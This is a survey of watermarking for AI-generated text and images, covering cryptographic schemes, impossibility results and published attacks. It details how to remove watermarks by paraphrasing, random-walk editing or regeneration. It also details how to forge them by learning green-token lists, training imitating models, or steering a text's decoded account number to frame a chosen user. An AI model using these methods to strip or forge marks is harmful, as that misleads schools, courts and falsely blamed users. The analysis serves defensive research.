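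Their main scheme is efficient. The model writes normally until the response has accumulated enough entropy, then uses that opening as a random seed for the keyed function that steers the later tokens. The detector can also find the mark in an unbroken excerpt with enough entropy. The scheme assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. This is about as safe as any hardness assumption, because secure digital signatures also require one-way functions.

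### Codes that look random

A watermark needs redundancy to survive edits throughout a text. Error-correcting codes provide it by adding extra bits, so that a receiver can recover a message even if some bits arrive wrong. A simple code repeats every bit three times. But redundancy creates a pattern, and an undetectable watermark can't have a pattern that people without the secret key can see.

Christ and Gunn resolved this with pseudorandom codes, whose redundancy can be detected only with a key. The key is a long list of parity checks. Each check covers a few positions in a bit string and passes if the bits there add up to an even number. The encoder produces a random string that passes all the checks, then flips some of its bits at random. The decoder counts how many checks a string passes. An unrelated string passes about half, while a codeword passes more, even after further damage.

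Checks that cover more positions are harder for an attacker to find, but they tolerate fewer errors. Take a codeword of 1,000 bits with 900 checks, in which 20% of the bits are wrong. If each check covers three positions, about 61% of the checks still hold, or 547 instead of the 450 expected by chance, so the decoder can reliably detect the codeword. But an attacker with enough codewords can find the checks by trying all 166 million combinations of three positions. If each check covers ten positions, there are about 3 × 10²³ combinations to try, but only 50.3% of the checks hold, or 453, which is too close to 450 for the decoder to detect the codeword. Christ and Gunn let the number of positions grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length, which works in theory once codewords are long enough.

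A watermarking scheme can treat the text as a string of bits and use a codeword to supply the randomness. Suppose the model would output a 1 with probability 30%. If the next bit of the codeword is 0, the model outputs 0. If it is 1, the model outputs 1 with probability 60%. Half of the codeword's bits are 1, so the overall probability is still 30%, but the text is now a noisy copy of the codeword. The detector runs the decoder on the text, and edits only add to the noise.

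The mark provably survives random changes to any fixed share of the bits, as long as that share is below one half. It also survives random deletions if the text doesn't repeat its words too often. Deletions matter because a user can ask the model to scatter emojis through its response and then remove them, which breaks up the unbroken passages that the 2023 scheme needs. These theorems don't cover paraphrasing, because a person who paraphrases a text doesn't edit it at random.

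*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that a watermark that is both undetectable and robust requires a pseudorandom code. The paper considers a model that outputs random bits. If its watermark is undetectable and survives a certain set of edits, then each response looks random but the detector still recognises it after those edits, so the watermark is itself a pseudorandom code. If an attacker can also query the detector, the code must stay secure against attackers who can query its decoder.

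### The assumptions behind the codes

The security of Christ and Gunn's codes depends on the hardness of a problem called learning parity with noise. An attacker sees whether sums of randomly chosen secret bits are odd or even, but some of these records are wrong. The assumption is that no efficient program can tell the records from coin tosses. One version of Christ and Gunn's proof needs this to hold even against attackers with far more than polynomial time. The other needs it to hold only against polynomial-time attackers, but adds a second assumption, called planted XOR, that nobody can efficiently detect that a few secretly chosen positions in otherwise random data always add up to an even number.

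The second assumption, as they first stated it, was false for the parameters in the paper. An anonymous reviewer pointed them to a theorem by other researchers that broke it. They had picked those parameters to simplify the notation, and different parameters avoided the attack without weakening any result. The version of the proof that uses only learning parity with noise was unaffected.

Christ and Gunn also found a gap in their proof of robustness. A long response contains several codewords, and the proof assumed that the errors in each one did not depend on the key. But the model's later text depends on its earlier text, which depends on the earlier codewords and therefore on the key. They fixed this by masking each codeword with a one-time pad.

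Both repairs concern the theory, where the designer can always choose longer codewords, but a real response has a limited length. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) estimates how much computation attacks on these codes require at specific sizes, and carries out attacks on real watermarks. Anyone who deploys such a code should therefore state how much computation the best known attack requires at the size they use, as cipher designers do.

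There is still a gap between theory and practice. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a scheme efficient enough to test on two language models, but its proof of undetectability applies to a separate, theoretical scheme. For images, *Reject and Report* (2026) proves that its watermark is undetectable even if the attacker chooses prompts adaptively, provided that the watermark's encryption produces output that looks random and its random number generator is secure.

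### Users who ask more than once

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) points out that earlier definitions of robustness covered only one response to one prompt. Someone writing an essay with a chatbot may instead ask for a draft, request changes and paste together the parts they like. The earlier definitions didn't guarantee that the pasted essay would be marked, let alone that the mark would survive further edits.

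In Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach's version of the game, the attacker chooses each prompt after reading the earlier responses, and may combine and edit those responses. The attacker wins if the final text still resembles enough blocks of the model's output but the detector misses it. The designer has to define what a block is, when text resembles one, and how many blocks are enough. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach proved that the 2023 scheme of Christ and colleagues is secure in this game, assuming only that one-way functions exist. They could only conjecture that the scheme based on pseudorandom codes is secure in it too. In an early version of their paper, they claimed that ordinary robustness implied adaptive robustness for certain schemes, but they later withdrew this claim as wrong.

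They also showed how to trace a text to a user. Their example is a bot that runs romance scams through a chatbot account. The victims won't check for watermarks, but the police could ask whose account produced the messages. Giving every user a separate key would work, but a detector would have to try them all, and ChatGPT had a reported 180 million monthly users at the time. A 28-bit number is enough to identify each of them. The scheme has two keys for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and marks the user's text with the 28 keys that match the bits of the user's number, so the detector has only 56 keys to try.

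Several users might mix their responses to confuse the detector. A technique used against film piracy, where distributors mark each reviewer's copy differently, still identifies at least one of these users without accusing an innocent one. The amount of model-written text it needs grows somewhat faster than the square of the number of users who work together. Anthropic says Claude's watermark, by contrast, carries no information about the user.

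### Detection by anyone

In all these schemes, the detector needs the secret key, so people have to send their texts to whoever holds it. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why this may be unacceptable. A patient may not want to share a medical record to learn whether a model wrote it. And if somebody accuses a company in court of generating a harmful text, the court can hardly rely on the company's own detector. Publishing the key would solve both problems, but then anyone could put the mark on any text.

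Their solution is to hide a digital signature in the response:

1. The model writes an opening passage normally.
2. The company computes a short digest of the passage and signs it with its secret key. It then adds error correction and masks the result so that it looks random.
3. The model writes the rest in blocks of several tokens, one block for each bit of the masked signature. It rewrites each block until a public function of the block gives the right bit.

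Anyone can recompute the bits from the blocks, remove the mask and check the signature with the company's public key. In the unforgeability game, the attacker has the public key and as many marked responses as it likes. It wins by producing a text that the detector accepts and that shares no run of tokens of a stated length with any of those responses. This is the forgery game for signatures, with passages in place of signed messages. Both games assume that the signature scheme is secure. If cryptanalysts break one scheme, the designer can use another.

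The mark is undetectable only to people without the public key, since it is designed so that anyone with the key can detect it. It also needs a lot of text. At ten tokens per bit, a 400-bit signature would take 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. Longer blocks contain more free choice and so hide the mark better, but they require even more text, and an edit anywhere in a block can spoil its bit. Fairoze and colleagues therefore promise only what they call weak robustness, meaning that the mark survives if a long enough passage is unchanged.

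A company could hand out limited detection keys as a middle option between secret and public detection. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) proposes keys that each work only on outputs with certain attributes. A key holder might use their key to help remove the watermark from other outputs, so the paper's robustness game gives the attacker one of these keys.

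### Why robustness and unforgeability pull apart

Suppose a company's model writes a leaflet that says "Do not give this medicine to children", and somebody deletes the word "not". A robust watermark survives the deletion of one word, so the detector still finds the company's mark in the leaflet, even though the leaflet now gives dangerous advice that the model never gave.

If a detector must accept every text within ten word changes of a marked one, anyone can change ten words of a marked text and get a text that the model did not write but the detector accepts. Better cryptography cannot prevent this. If every such text counts as a forgery, no watermark can be both robust to edits and unforgeable. A definition of unforgeability for robust watermarks therefore has to exempt some altered texts, and these can include malicious edits.

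Christ and Gunn address this with two detectors. Their extended scheme uses the pseudorandom code to hide a signature on the text generated so far. A robust detector, which needs a secret key, checks for signs that a model was involved, as a teacher would want. A public detector, which is deliberately not robust, reports only passages that the model produced word for word. After the deletion, the first detector would still flag the leaflet, but the second would not attribute the altered sentence to the model.

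Fairoze and colleagues' definition of forgery excludes any text that copies a long enough run of tokens from a real response. Pasting a marked paragraph into a hateful article therefore doesn't count as forgery, although readers may well blame the company for the whole article. Their signature also covers only the opening passage. The words that follow carry the signature's bits, and the error correction used to handle predictable stretches of text can also repair a bit damaged by swapping a word.

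*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) reports that later work by Fairoze and others defined a watermark that is at once robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable. Such a watermark can exist in principle, but it won't be practical until bits embedded in text can better survive edits.

Anthropic says a positive result from its detector means that Claude was probably involved at some point. It also says that the detector can't distinguish a text Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited, and that somebody may have changed the text since. A court or newspaper that treated a positive result as proof that Claude wrote a particular sentence would be relying on unforgeability, which Anthropic has not claimed.

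## Can a watermark survive an attacker who wants to remove it?

The robustness proofs in the previous section cover specified kinds of edits, such as random changes to fewer than half of a text's bits, but a student who wants to hand in generated work can edit it in any way. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) distinguish weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark survives only the edits its designer has specified, which must include at least copying and pasting. A strong watermark survives any attack that uses limited computing power and doesn't make the output significantly worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold.

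The paper's attacker doesn't have to preserve the text's meaning. If the prompt asked for an essay, any essay that would get the same grade will do. The paper represents the grade with a quality function, which scores each answer to a prompt from 0 to 1. The attacker wins if the new answer evades the detector and scores at least as high as the original.

### Two assumptions and a random walk

The first assumption is that the attacker has a quality oracle, which scores any answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an answer is no harder than writing one, so even the watermarked model could do the scoring. The second is that the attacker has a perturbation oracle, which makes a small random change to an answer and has at least some fixed chance of keeping its quality. That chance can be low, because the attacker can use the quality oracle to reject changes that make the answer worse.

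The attacker applies one change after another and keeps only those that leave the answer good. This process is a random walk through the set of all good answers to the prompt. The second assumption also requires the walk to mix. A series of small changes must be able to turn any good answer into any other without producing a bad one along the way, and after enough steps the walk's position must no longer depend on where it started.

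Suppose the detector has a false positive rate of 1%. For any essay written without the key, at most 1% of the possible keys would make the detector flag it. The watermarked essay depends on the key, but the random changes and the grading don't. Once the walk has mixed, the resulting essay is nearly independent of the key, so the detector misses it about 99% of the time. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme. A designer could prevent this only by accepting a high false positive rate, which would make the detector useless.

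The basic version of the theorem guarantees about half that success rate, because it assumes mixing only among answers of roughly median quality or better, and the watermarked answer may be worse than that. With a false positive rate of 10%, it guarantees that the attacker succeeds about 45% of the time. A fuller version also assumes mixing among weaker answers, and its guarantee approaches 90%.

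If a prompt has only one good answer, the walk has nowhere to go, but such an answer can't carry a watermark anyway.

The theorem applies to every scheme in the previous section, including those based on pseudorandom codes. It is consistent with their proofs, which establish only weak robustness. The attacker may still need a long walk, because the number of changes required grows with the mixing time, and the theorem doesn't show that the mixing time is short for real texts.

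Zhang and colleagues expect better models to help the attacker. In a thought experiment, the attacker adds an arbitrary mathematical condition to the request, strict enough that only one good answer is likely to meet it. A model that could meet the condition would have no choice of answers left in which to hide a watermark, though models in 2023 could not do so.

### The 2023 experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the attack against three watermarks, using news articles of about 200 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. KGW makes the model more likely to choose tokens from a "green" set that changes with the preceding text. Unigram uses the same green set throughout, and EXP uses a key to determine the model's random choices, much as Aaronson's rule does. The detection score is the number of standard deviations by which a text's watermark statistic exceeds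 the average for unmarked text. GPT-4 compared each attacked article with the original on a scale from −1 (the original is much better) to +1 (the attacked version is much better).

| Watermark | Average detection score before | After | GPT-4's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.088 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.081 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.068 |

A detector with a false positive rate of 5% flags texts that score above 1.645. After the attack, the average score of the KGW articles was just below that threshold, so many individual articles must still have been flagged. But a school that wrongly accused one honest student in 20 would soon stop using the detector, and at a stricter threshold more of the attacked articles would have escaped detection.

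The model that made the changes was too weak to write the articles itself. In all 40 comparisons, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's article to one that the weaker model wrote alone, so the attacked articles stayed readable because of the quality oracle. But that oracle sometimes included a final check by GPT-3.5, which could have written an unmarked article from scratch. The quality judgements also cover only successful attacks, and none were made by people.

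### Does the walk get far enough?

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on texts from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, and concluded that neither held in practice.

To test whether the walk mixed, they took two answers to the same prompt and repeatedly altered one of them, up to 1,000 times when each change was to a single word. They then asked a language model which of the two answers the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. Llama identified the right answer in 98.84% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models identified it in the remaining 53, so the walks had clearly not mixed.

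They also doubt that a chain of good texts always connects one good answer to another. If *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers to a request for a story, a walk from one to the other has to pass through muddled blends of the two, which a strict quality oracle would reject.

This test measures whether a text still resembles its source, but the attacker only needs to remove the watermark. A story can keep its plot while losing the key-dependent pattern in its wording. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' own results, rewriting sentence by sentence removed one of their watermarks from 75% of texts, yet the models could still trace every text altered this way to its source. An attack can therefore succeed without mixing, although mixing guarantees success.

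Their evidence about the quality oracle is harder to dismiss. Volunteers judged 795 altered texts against the originals, and the researchers compared these judgements with those of automatic graders. The best grader, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, scored 77.4% on F1, which accounts for both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. The volunteers judged about a quarter of the texts it approved to be worse than the originals, and such mistakes accumulate over the hundreds of steps in an attack.

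Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested seven kinds of edit against each of three watermarks. The edits removed the watermark 26.1% of the time on average, and 10.5% after the researchers discounted texts that people judged to be worse. But these averages include kinds of edit that almost never worked, and an attacker who knew the scheme would choose the most effective one. The table shows the most effective edit against each watermark after human review. SIR is a watermark that chooses its favoured words by the meaning of the preceding text, and Adaptive marks only passages where the model has many options.

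| Watermark | Best kind of edit | Removed | Removed with quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | One sentence at a time | 74.7% | 48.6% |
| KGW | Six tokens at a time | 32.4% | 22.7% |
| Adaptive | The whole document | 45.2% | 18.1% |

The last column is rough because people reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination. The attacks could also have been stronger, because the researchers saved money by guiding them with a grader whose F1 score was 69.8%.

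The theorem is conditional on its assumptions, so no experiment of this kind can refute it. Harel-Canada and colleagues showed that the assumptions failed for the graders and methods available in early 2025. They acknowledge that better graders could make the attack viable and that they couldn't test much longer walks. One kind of whole-document edit took 213 seconds per step. Better and faster models weaken both obstacles. They may also help with the gap between *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings*, because a model that can rewrite whole scenes well can jump across it.

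*Disappearing Ink* (2025) objects that a general quality oracle is impossible for computer code. The oracle would have to decide whether any given program does what the prompt asked, and by a classic result related to the halting problem, no algorithm can do that for every program, however good models become. The theorem supports this objection, but the objection protects few real watermarks, because an attacker can use changes already known to preserve a program's behaviour and doesn't need an oracle to check them. *Disappearing Ink* itself breaks a common family of code watermarks with obfuscation, which is a rewrite of this kind.

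Both papers exclude attackers who have an equally good model that doesn't add a watermark, because such attackers have no reason to remove one. These attackers exist, since anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls how it picks words and can leave the watermark out.

### Attackers with limited edits

A weak watermark can be useful, for example to keep AI-written text out of training data. Whether it survives ordinary editing depends on how much of the text changes and how long the text is. In the previous section's 200-token example, the model had two equally likely choices at every position, and the score was about 7 standard deviations above that of unmarked text. Suppose the key function reads the four preceding tokens. After editing, a token then still counts towards the watermark only if it and those four are unchanged.

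If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, 59% of the positions remain intact (0.9⁵), and the score falls to about 4.2 standard deviations above the average. If they replace 30%, only 17% remain intact and the score falls to 1.2, which is too low for a detector to tell the text from unmarked text. In a text ten times as long, replacing 30% would leave a score of about 3.8.

In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) attacked 100 texts from each of three watermarking schemes. They replaced up to 30% of content words with synonyms, deleted up to 10% of tokens, translated texts into another language and back, and paraphrased them with small models. The attacks ran on a single consumer graphics card and took about three minutes per text for Unigram and about six for the other two schemes.

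Their highest success rates were 23% against Unigram and 14% against SynthID-Text, but these figures understate how many texts would escape detection. For Unigram, they counted an attack as successful only if the detection score fell below 0, roughly the average for unmarked text. After the best paraphraser, the median score was 1.21, so a detector with the usual threshold of 1.645 would have missed more than half of the texts.

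SynthID-Text's score is an average that should be close to 0.5 for unmarked text. In tests, marked texts averaged 0.563 and unmarked ones 0.501, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Deleting up to 10% of the tokens lowered the average for marked texts to 0.514, less than two standard deviations above the unmarked average. The score fell more than the calculation for Aaronson's rule would suggest. The watermark should be easier to detect in longer texts after such deletions, because their scores vary less, but providers should publish figures for their own detectors.

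Fairoze and colleagues claimed only weak robustness for their publicly detectable watermark, and every kind of edit tested, even swapping words, removed it every time.

The edits also differed in how much they damaged the text. Replacing words with synonyms left about ten times as many grammatical errors in SynthID-Text's output. The best paraphraser left almost none, but it lowered an automatic measure of similarity in meaning by about 13%. That drop matters to someone who needs to keep the original content, but less to Zhang and colleagues' attacker, who only wants another good essay.

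A designer can also exclude paraphrasing from the threat model. *Look It Up* (2026), whose scheme hides a short message in text, limits its attacker to changing 10% of the tokens and excludes heavy rewriting by people or other models. It argues that anyone able to do that could generate an unmarked text instead. This exclusion makes the limits of a weak watermark clear, but it is doubtful for the intended use, short texts generated at scale. Someone who runs thousands of automated accounts can add a paraphrasing step to the software once and apply it to every post.

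Automatic rewriting is also among the best attacks. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared removal attacks on several families of watermark and counted an attack as successful only if the text also passed an automatic quality check. On news-style web text, a specialised attack that looks for suspicious passages removed the most watermarks, but asking a language model to rewrite the text succeeded more often once quality was counted. The rewriting used no information about the key, the detector or the scheme. Similarly, in a case study of KGW, attacks that first recovered information about the watermark often did worse than the best general ones. A designer who tests only against specialised attacks may therefore miss one that any chatbot user could try.

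### Watermarks in the meaning of sentences

Paraphrasing changes words but mostly preserves meaning, so some designers put the watermark in the meaning. A model called an encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space where similar sentences lie close together. A secret key marks some regions of this space as valid. In the basic version, the language model redrafts each sentence until it falls in a valid region, and the detector counts how many sentences do. A paraphrase should be close enough to the original to fall in the same region.

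Designers had mostly tested watermarks against attackers who paraphrase one sentence at a time. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, tested an attacker who can also reorder, split and merge sentences. This attacker knows the algorithm but sees only the finished text, has a limited number of attempts, and uses a weaker model than the provider's. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the text at a 5% false positive rate and the text keeps at least 90% of its content by an automatic measure. Against four existing schemes, the attack succeeded on 32.6% to 47.9% of documents.

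They then designed a scheme that ignores sentence order and divides the text by meaning instead of punctuation. Attacks adapted to it succeeded on 10.8% of documents. It scored 4.4 percentage points lower on their measure of text quality than the scheme they had started from. When they gave the attacker the detector and its secret key, the success rate rose to 39.7%, compared with 65.5% for the earlier scheme.

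These results are better evidence than a test with an off-the-shelf paraphraser, because the attack was adaptive and had to preserve the content. But the designers attacked their own scheme, and they considered only attackers with weaker models, which excludes a user who asks another company's best model for a rewrite.

Newer attacks also take less time than the random walk. *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* (2026) removes watermarks by combining several models while they generate text. For each of the five schemes tested, fewer than 43% of texts remained detectable, and the attack beat the random walk on four of them. It took at most 2.4 times as long as ordinary generation, and about a sixth as long as competing methods. The attack suits someone who controls the models, since it doesn't start from a finished text.

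### Making an image again

An attacker can remove an image watermark by using a generative model to regenerate the image. The model redraws parts of the image or cleans up a noisy copy, filling in new details. The result looks much the same but may no longer contain the faint pattern that carried the watermark.

Zhang and colleagues applied their random walk to images by redrawing small patches. They tested it on two watermarks for the image generator Stable Diffusion, one of which, Stable Signature, is built into the generator. After the attack, the average probability of getting a detector result at least as strong by chance rose from about six in a million to 5.9% for Stable Signature, and from about 18 in a million to 20.6% for the other watermark. GPT-4 rated the attacked images slightly worse, by 0.09 and 0.14 respectively on the same scale as before. Zhang and colleagues call these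 results preliminary because the model that redrew the patches was not much weaker than the ones that made the images.

Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier proofs that certain image watermarks can be removed. Zhao and others proved this for watermarks added to a finished image through changes of limited size. Saberi and others proved it for schemes that alter the generator's output only slightly, and also attacked other schemes by training a substitute for the detector. The smaller the change a watermark makes to the image, the less noise an attacker needs to hide it, so a designer has to trade invisibility against robustness.

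Watermarks added earlier in image generation may be harder to remove. Many image generators turn a list of random numbers, called a latent, into a picture, so a designer can hide the watermark in the latent. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (2025) uses a secret random rotation to conceal the watermark's directions in the latent. An attacker who sees many marked outputs learns nothing about those directions, because ordinary random latents look the same after any rotation. The paper proves that changing the latent by a given amount then removes the watermark no better than adding random noise of the same size. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) extends this kind of proof to attackers who can also query the detector.

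These proofs concern weak watermarks, and they don't contradict the impossibility theorem. They compare attacks that move the latent the same distance, but people judge the image itself. Regeneration can move the latent a long way and still produce an image that serves the attacker's purpose. The proofs do rule out removing the watermark with a small, carefully chosen change, which is how many adversarial examples fool classifiers.

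In April 2026, a developer known as Aloshdenny claimed to have decoded the SynthID watermark in Google's images, but admitted to only confusing the detector without erasing the mark, according to Punto Informatico. A Google spokesperson denied that the developer's tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks.

### What a provider can claim

A good watermark can survive casual copying. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that SynthID's image watermark was still detectable in a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell after people had taken screenshots and reposted it on several platforms. A signed label in the file's metadata would not have survived a screenshot. Anthropic says Claude's text watermark also survives copying and pasting.

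People who try to remove a watermark often use tools that leave the words unchanged. Within days of Anthropic's announcement, developers were offering tools to clean Claude's output, including a project with more than 4,500 stars on GitHub. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reports that these tools often strip only metadata or hidden characters. Claude's text watermark uses neither, so stripping them doesn't affect it. The tools' makers also couldn't check their claims, because Anthropic had not yet released a detector.

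A provider should say how much ordinary editing its watermark survives. Anthropic says that heavy editing, paraphrase and translation can remove Claude's watermark. That is candid, but a teacher can't tell from it whether an essay with a fifth of its words changed would still test positive. A more useful claim would include the share of texts detected at a stated length, false positive rate and amount of editing, and whether the test included a rewrite by another model.

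No provider can currently claim that a text watermark will survive a determined attacker. At most, it can report how often the best attacks tried so far succeed, what they cost, how good the resulting text is, and when they were tested, since better models will make them cheaper. A watermark may still be worth having. In TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, the computer scientist Tom Goldstein describes watermarking as harm reduction that catches less sophisticated fakes even if it misses the best ones. His colleague Soheil Feizi doubts that it is a good use of companies' resources.

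Anthropic suggests that once someone has replaced every word, it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person replaced the words, but if a second model did, AI still wrote all of the text, and the detector for the first model's watermark will probably find nothing. A school should therefore not treat a negative result as evidence that a student wrote an essay.

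## Can a watermark be forged, and what does a detector give away?

A forged watermark harms the company or user it points to, and testing only whether a watermark can be removed does not measure this risk. In *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026) tested both removal and forgery on eight existing watermarks and one of their own. Unigram, which favours the same "green" tokens throughout, lost only 15% of its signal to the most damaging edit, but its detector accepted nearly every text produced by the most effective forgery attack. SynthID-Text lost 66% of its signal, but its detector accepted only 6% of forgeries, about the same as its false-positive rate.

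A forger may have many watermarked texts, one watermarked text, or access to a detector, and each allows a different attack.

### Learning the rule from marked text

With enough marked text, an attacker can count words to find which ones the key makes more likely. Suppose half of all tokens are green, and the watermark multiplies their probabilities by 7.4, a common setting, then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. If the two halves started out equally likely, each green token becomes 1.76 times as likely as before, and every other token 0.24 times. A word that appears 100 times in ordinary text would then appear about 176 times in marked text if it is green, and about 24 times if it isn't. The gap is smaller in real text, where often only a few tokens are likely, but it becomes clearer with more text. The attacker then writes new text that favours green words.

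If the green set changes with the preceding token, the attacker counts separately for each preceding token, which works because common words recur often. If the set depends on the four preceding tokens, most combinations appear only once, so there is nothing to count. Jovanović and others turned counting into a practical attack in 2024, and Carmona and colleagues used it as one of their three forgers. In their tests, a forgery counted as a success if the real detector flagged it at a false positive rate of 5%, whatever the text said. The last column of the table gives the share of the detector's advantage over guessing that was lost to the most damaging edit.

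| Watermark | What selects the favoured tokens, besides the key | Forgeries accepted | Signal lost to editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing | 100% | 15% |
| KGW, short context | The preceding token | 94% | 37% |
| SIR | The meaning of the preceding text | 87% | 25% |
| KeyedLex | The grammar of the preceding sentence | 33% | 53% |
| SynthID-Text | The preceding tokens | 6% | 66% |
| KGW, long context | The four preceding tokens | 5% | 93% |

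A watermarking rule that rarely changes survives rewording, but an attacker can observe it many times. Since providers publish their designs, an attacker can look up a watermark's weakness and choose an attack that exploits it.

Carmona and colleagues' own scheme, KeyedLex, is a compromise that switches between four secret lists of favoured tokens according to the grammar of the previous sentence. Its detector tries all four lists. On a second model, Mistral-7B, the detector accepted 56% of the texts from a forger who had trained a model to imitate the watermark, so detecting the watermark is poor evidence of where a text came from.

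Small design choices greatly affect how easily a watermark can be forged. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, from Meta and the University of Maryland, reports that a learning-based attack forged the watermark in most texts when the key function used the two preceding tokens, but in at most 3% when it used three.

Arabi and colleagues designed TANGO, their watermark for diffusion language models, to prevent forgery by counting single tokens. The key sorts all tokens into colours, and the colour of a nearby token determines which colour the model favours next. With two colours and the numbers above, a token is 1.76 times as likely as usual half the time and 0.24 times as likely the other half, so on average it is exactly as likely as usual. An attacker therefore learns nothing from single-token counts, and the detector accepted none of the forgeries based on them. An attacker who knows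 the design can count pairs of tokens instead. Those forgeries succeeded less often than forgeries of a fixed list at every setting tested, but the proof covers only attackers who count single tokens.

### Training a model to imitate the mark

An attacker can also forge a watermark without working out its rule, by training a model on marked text until the model's output carries the mark. Gu and others showed this in 2024, and found that marks keyed to long contexts were much harder to learn. These attacks usually need thousands of examples.

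In *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), the attacker collects 100 unmarked texts and asks the watermarked model to paraphrase each one. The attacker then trains a small model to paraphrase the same texts. For each word the small model chooses, a reference model estimates how likely the word is given the original text and how likely it is given the marked paraphrase. Training rewards words that the marked paraphrase makes likelier, with a larger reward where there was more freedom to choose, and also rewards preserving the meaning. Training took about an hour and a half on four graphics processors, and the attacker had no access to the key, the detector or any details of the scheme.

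A forgery counted as successful if the detector flagged it and its automatically measured similarity to the original exceeded 0.7. Against a watermark called PF, a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 62.0% of the time, compared with 6.0% for a baseline trained on 10,000 examples.

The contrast is starkest for PF. With an even smaller model, the same kind of baseline succeeded against another watermark, EWD, 42.3% of the time. But the PF result casts doubt on Carmona and colleagues' statement that the family of watermarks providers use "cannot be forged", because PF is related to SynthID-Text and also uses the key only to settle random choices. Their statement is better supported if it is limited to the three forgers they tried.

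The definition of a successful forgery can affect the measured success rate as much as the choice of attack does. Carmona and colleagues trained models on 10,000 watermarked texts, and the detector accepted at least 97% of the resulting Unigram forgeries. In the *RLSpoofer* tests, a model trained on 10,000 examples forged Unigram only 13.8% of the time. The models and detector settings differed, but so did the task, because only the *RLSpoofer* tests required the model to add the watermark to a given text without changing its meaning. Someone who wants to blame a company for a particular statement faces that harder task.

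### Starting from one genuine text

A forger with a single marked text can edit it and leave the watermark mostly intact, like the person who deleted the word "not" from the medical leaflet. In the earlier 200-token example, changing one token spoils at most five positions and lowers the score from about 7 standard deviations to about 6.9.

In their removal tests, the Meta and Maryland researchers replaced a random 10% of the words in texts marked with Aaronson's rule. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector still flagged 98.5% of the texts. The researchers did not try to change what the texts said, but the detector's result does not depend on meaning. If forgery means making a marked text say something false while keeping the mark, a forger would therefore succeed nearly every time, without learning anything about the key.

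The forger may not need to edit, because material that Claude only translated or converted can also carry Anthropic's mark. If Claude translates a libellous article that a person wrote, the translation is marked throughout. This would not be a forgery under any security game, because the model did produce those words, but a reader who sees only the detector's result may blame the model for the libel.

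### Pinning a text on one user

Some watermarks carry an account number, so a forger can choose a particular person to blame. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *Pin It on Anyone*, rewrite a text so that the provider's decoder reads a different number. They attacked five schemes, including one called MPAC. For each short run of preceding tokens, MPAC's key picks one position in the account number and divides the vocabulary into two halves. The model favours one half if the account has a 0 at that position, and the other half if it has a 1. The attack works like this:

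1. The attacker opens several accounts whose numbers they know. They compare each account's probabilities for the next token with those of the unwatermarked model, which shows which half the account favours.
2. They compare the accounts with one another. Suppose the numbers are 0000, 0011 and 0101. If the first two accounts favour the same half and the third favours the other, the hidden position must be the second, the only place where the first two numbers agree and the third differs.
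3. To blame user 0110, who has a 1 in that position, they paraphrase the text with words from the half that account 0000 does not favour. They repeat this for every word.

The attack fails when the attacker has too few accounts to tell the positions apart. If the attacker has one account with an eight-digit number, and the victim's number differs from it in four places, the attacker cannot know which four positions to change. There are 70 possibilities, and Batorski and colleagues prove that, under certain symmetry assumptions, no attacker can succeed more than one time in 70. Each additional account can double the number of positions the attacker can distinguish.

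An attack counts as successful only if the decoder reads exactly the chosen number. With eight accounts for 8-digit numbers and twelve for 16-digit ones, the attack on MPAC succeeded on 96% to 100% of texts, depending on the model. Language models rated the rewrites' faithfulness to the originals at 2.3 to 3.2 out of 5, compared with 3.1 to 3.6 for ordinary paraphrases. An unfaithful rewrite can still harm the victim if the text is incriminating.

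The attacker needs the numbers hidden in their own accounts, the full list of next-token probabilities, and the unwatermarked model. Most customers don't have all three. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but for a closed one the attacker would probably be an insider. To defend against this, a provider can keep the account numbers secret, withhold the probabilities, or use a separate key for each account. The attack also relies on seeing the watermark change the probabilities, so it would not work in this form against the undetectable tracing scheme of Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach.

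### What a detector's answers reveal

A watermark detector is a classifier with two classes, marked and unmarked. In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) noticed that watermarking and machine-learning researchers had been inventing the same attacks separately. An attacker can remove a mark by using the detector to find the smallest change that moves an image from marked to unmarked, which is also how attackers make adversarial examples. An attacker can also learn the mark itself, which corresponds to extracting a model from its outputs, and then put the mark on anything.

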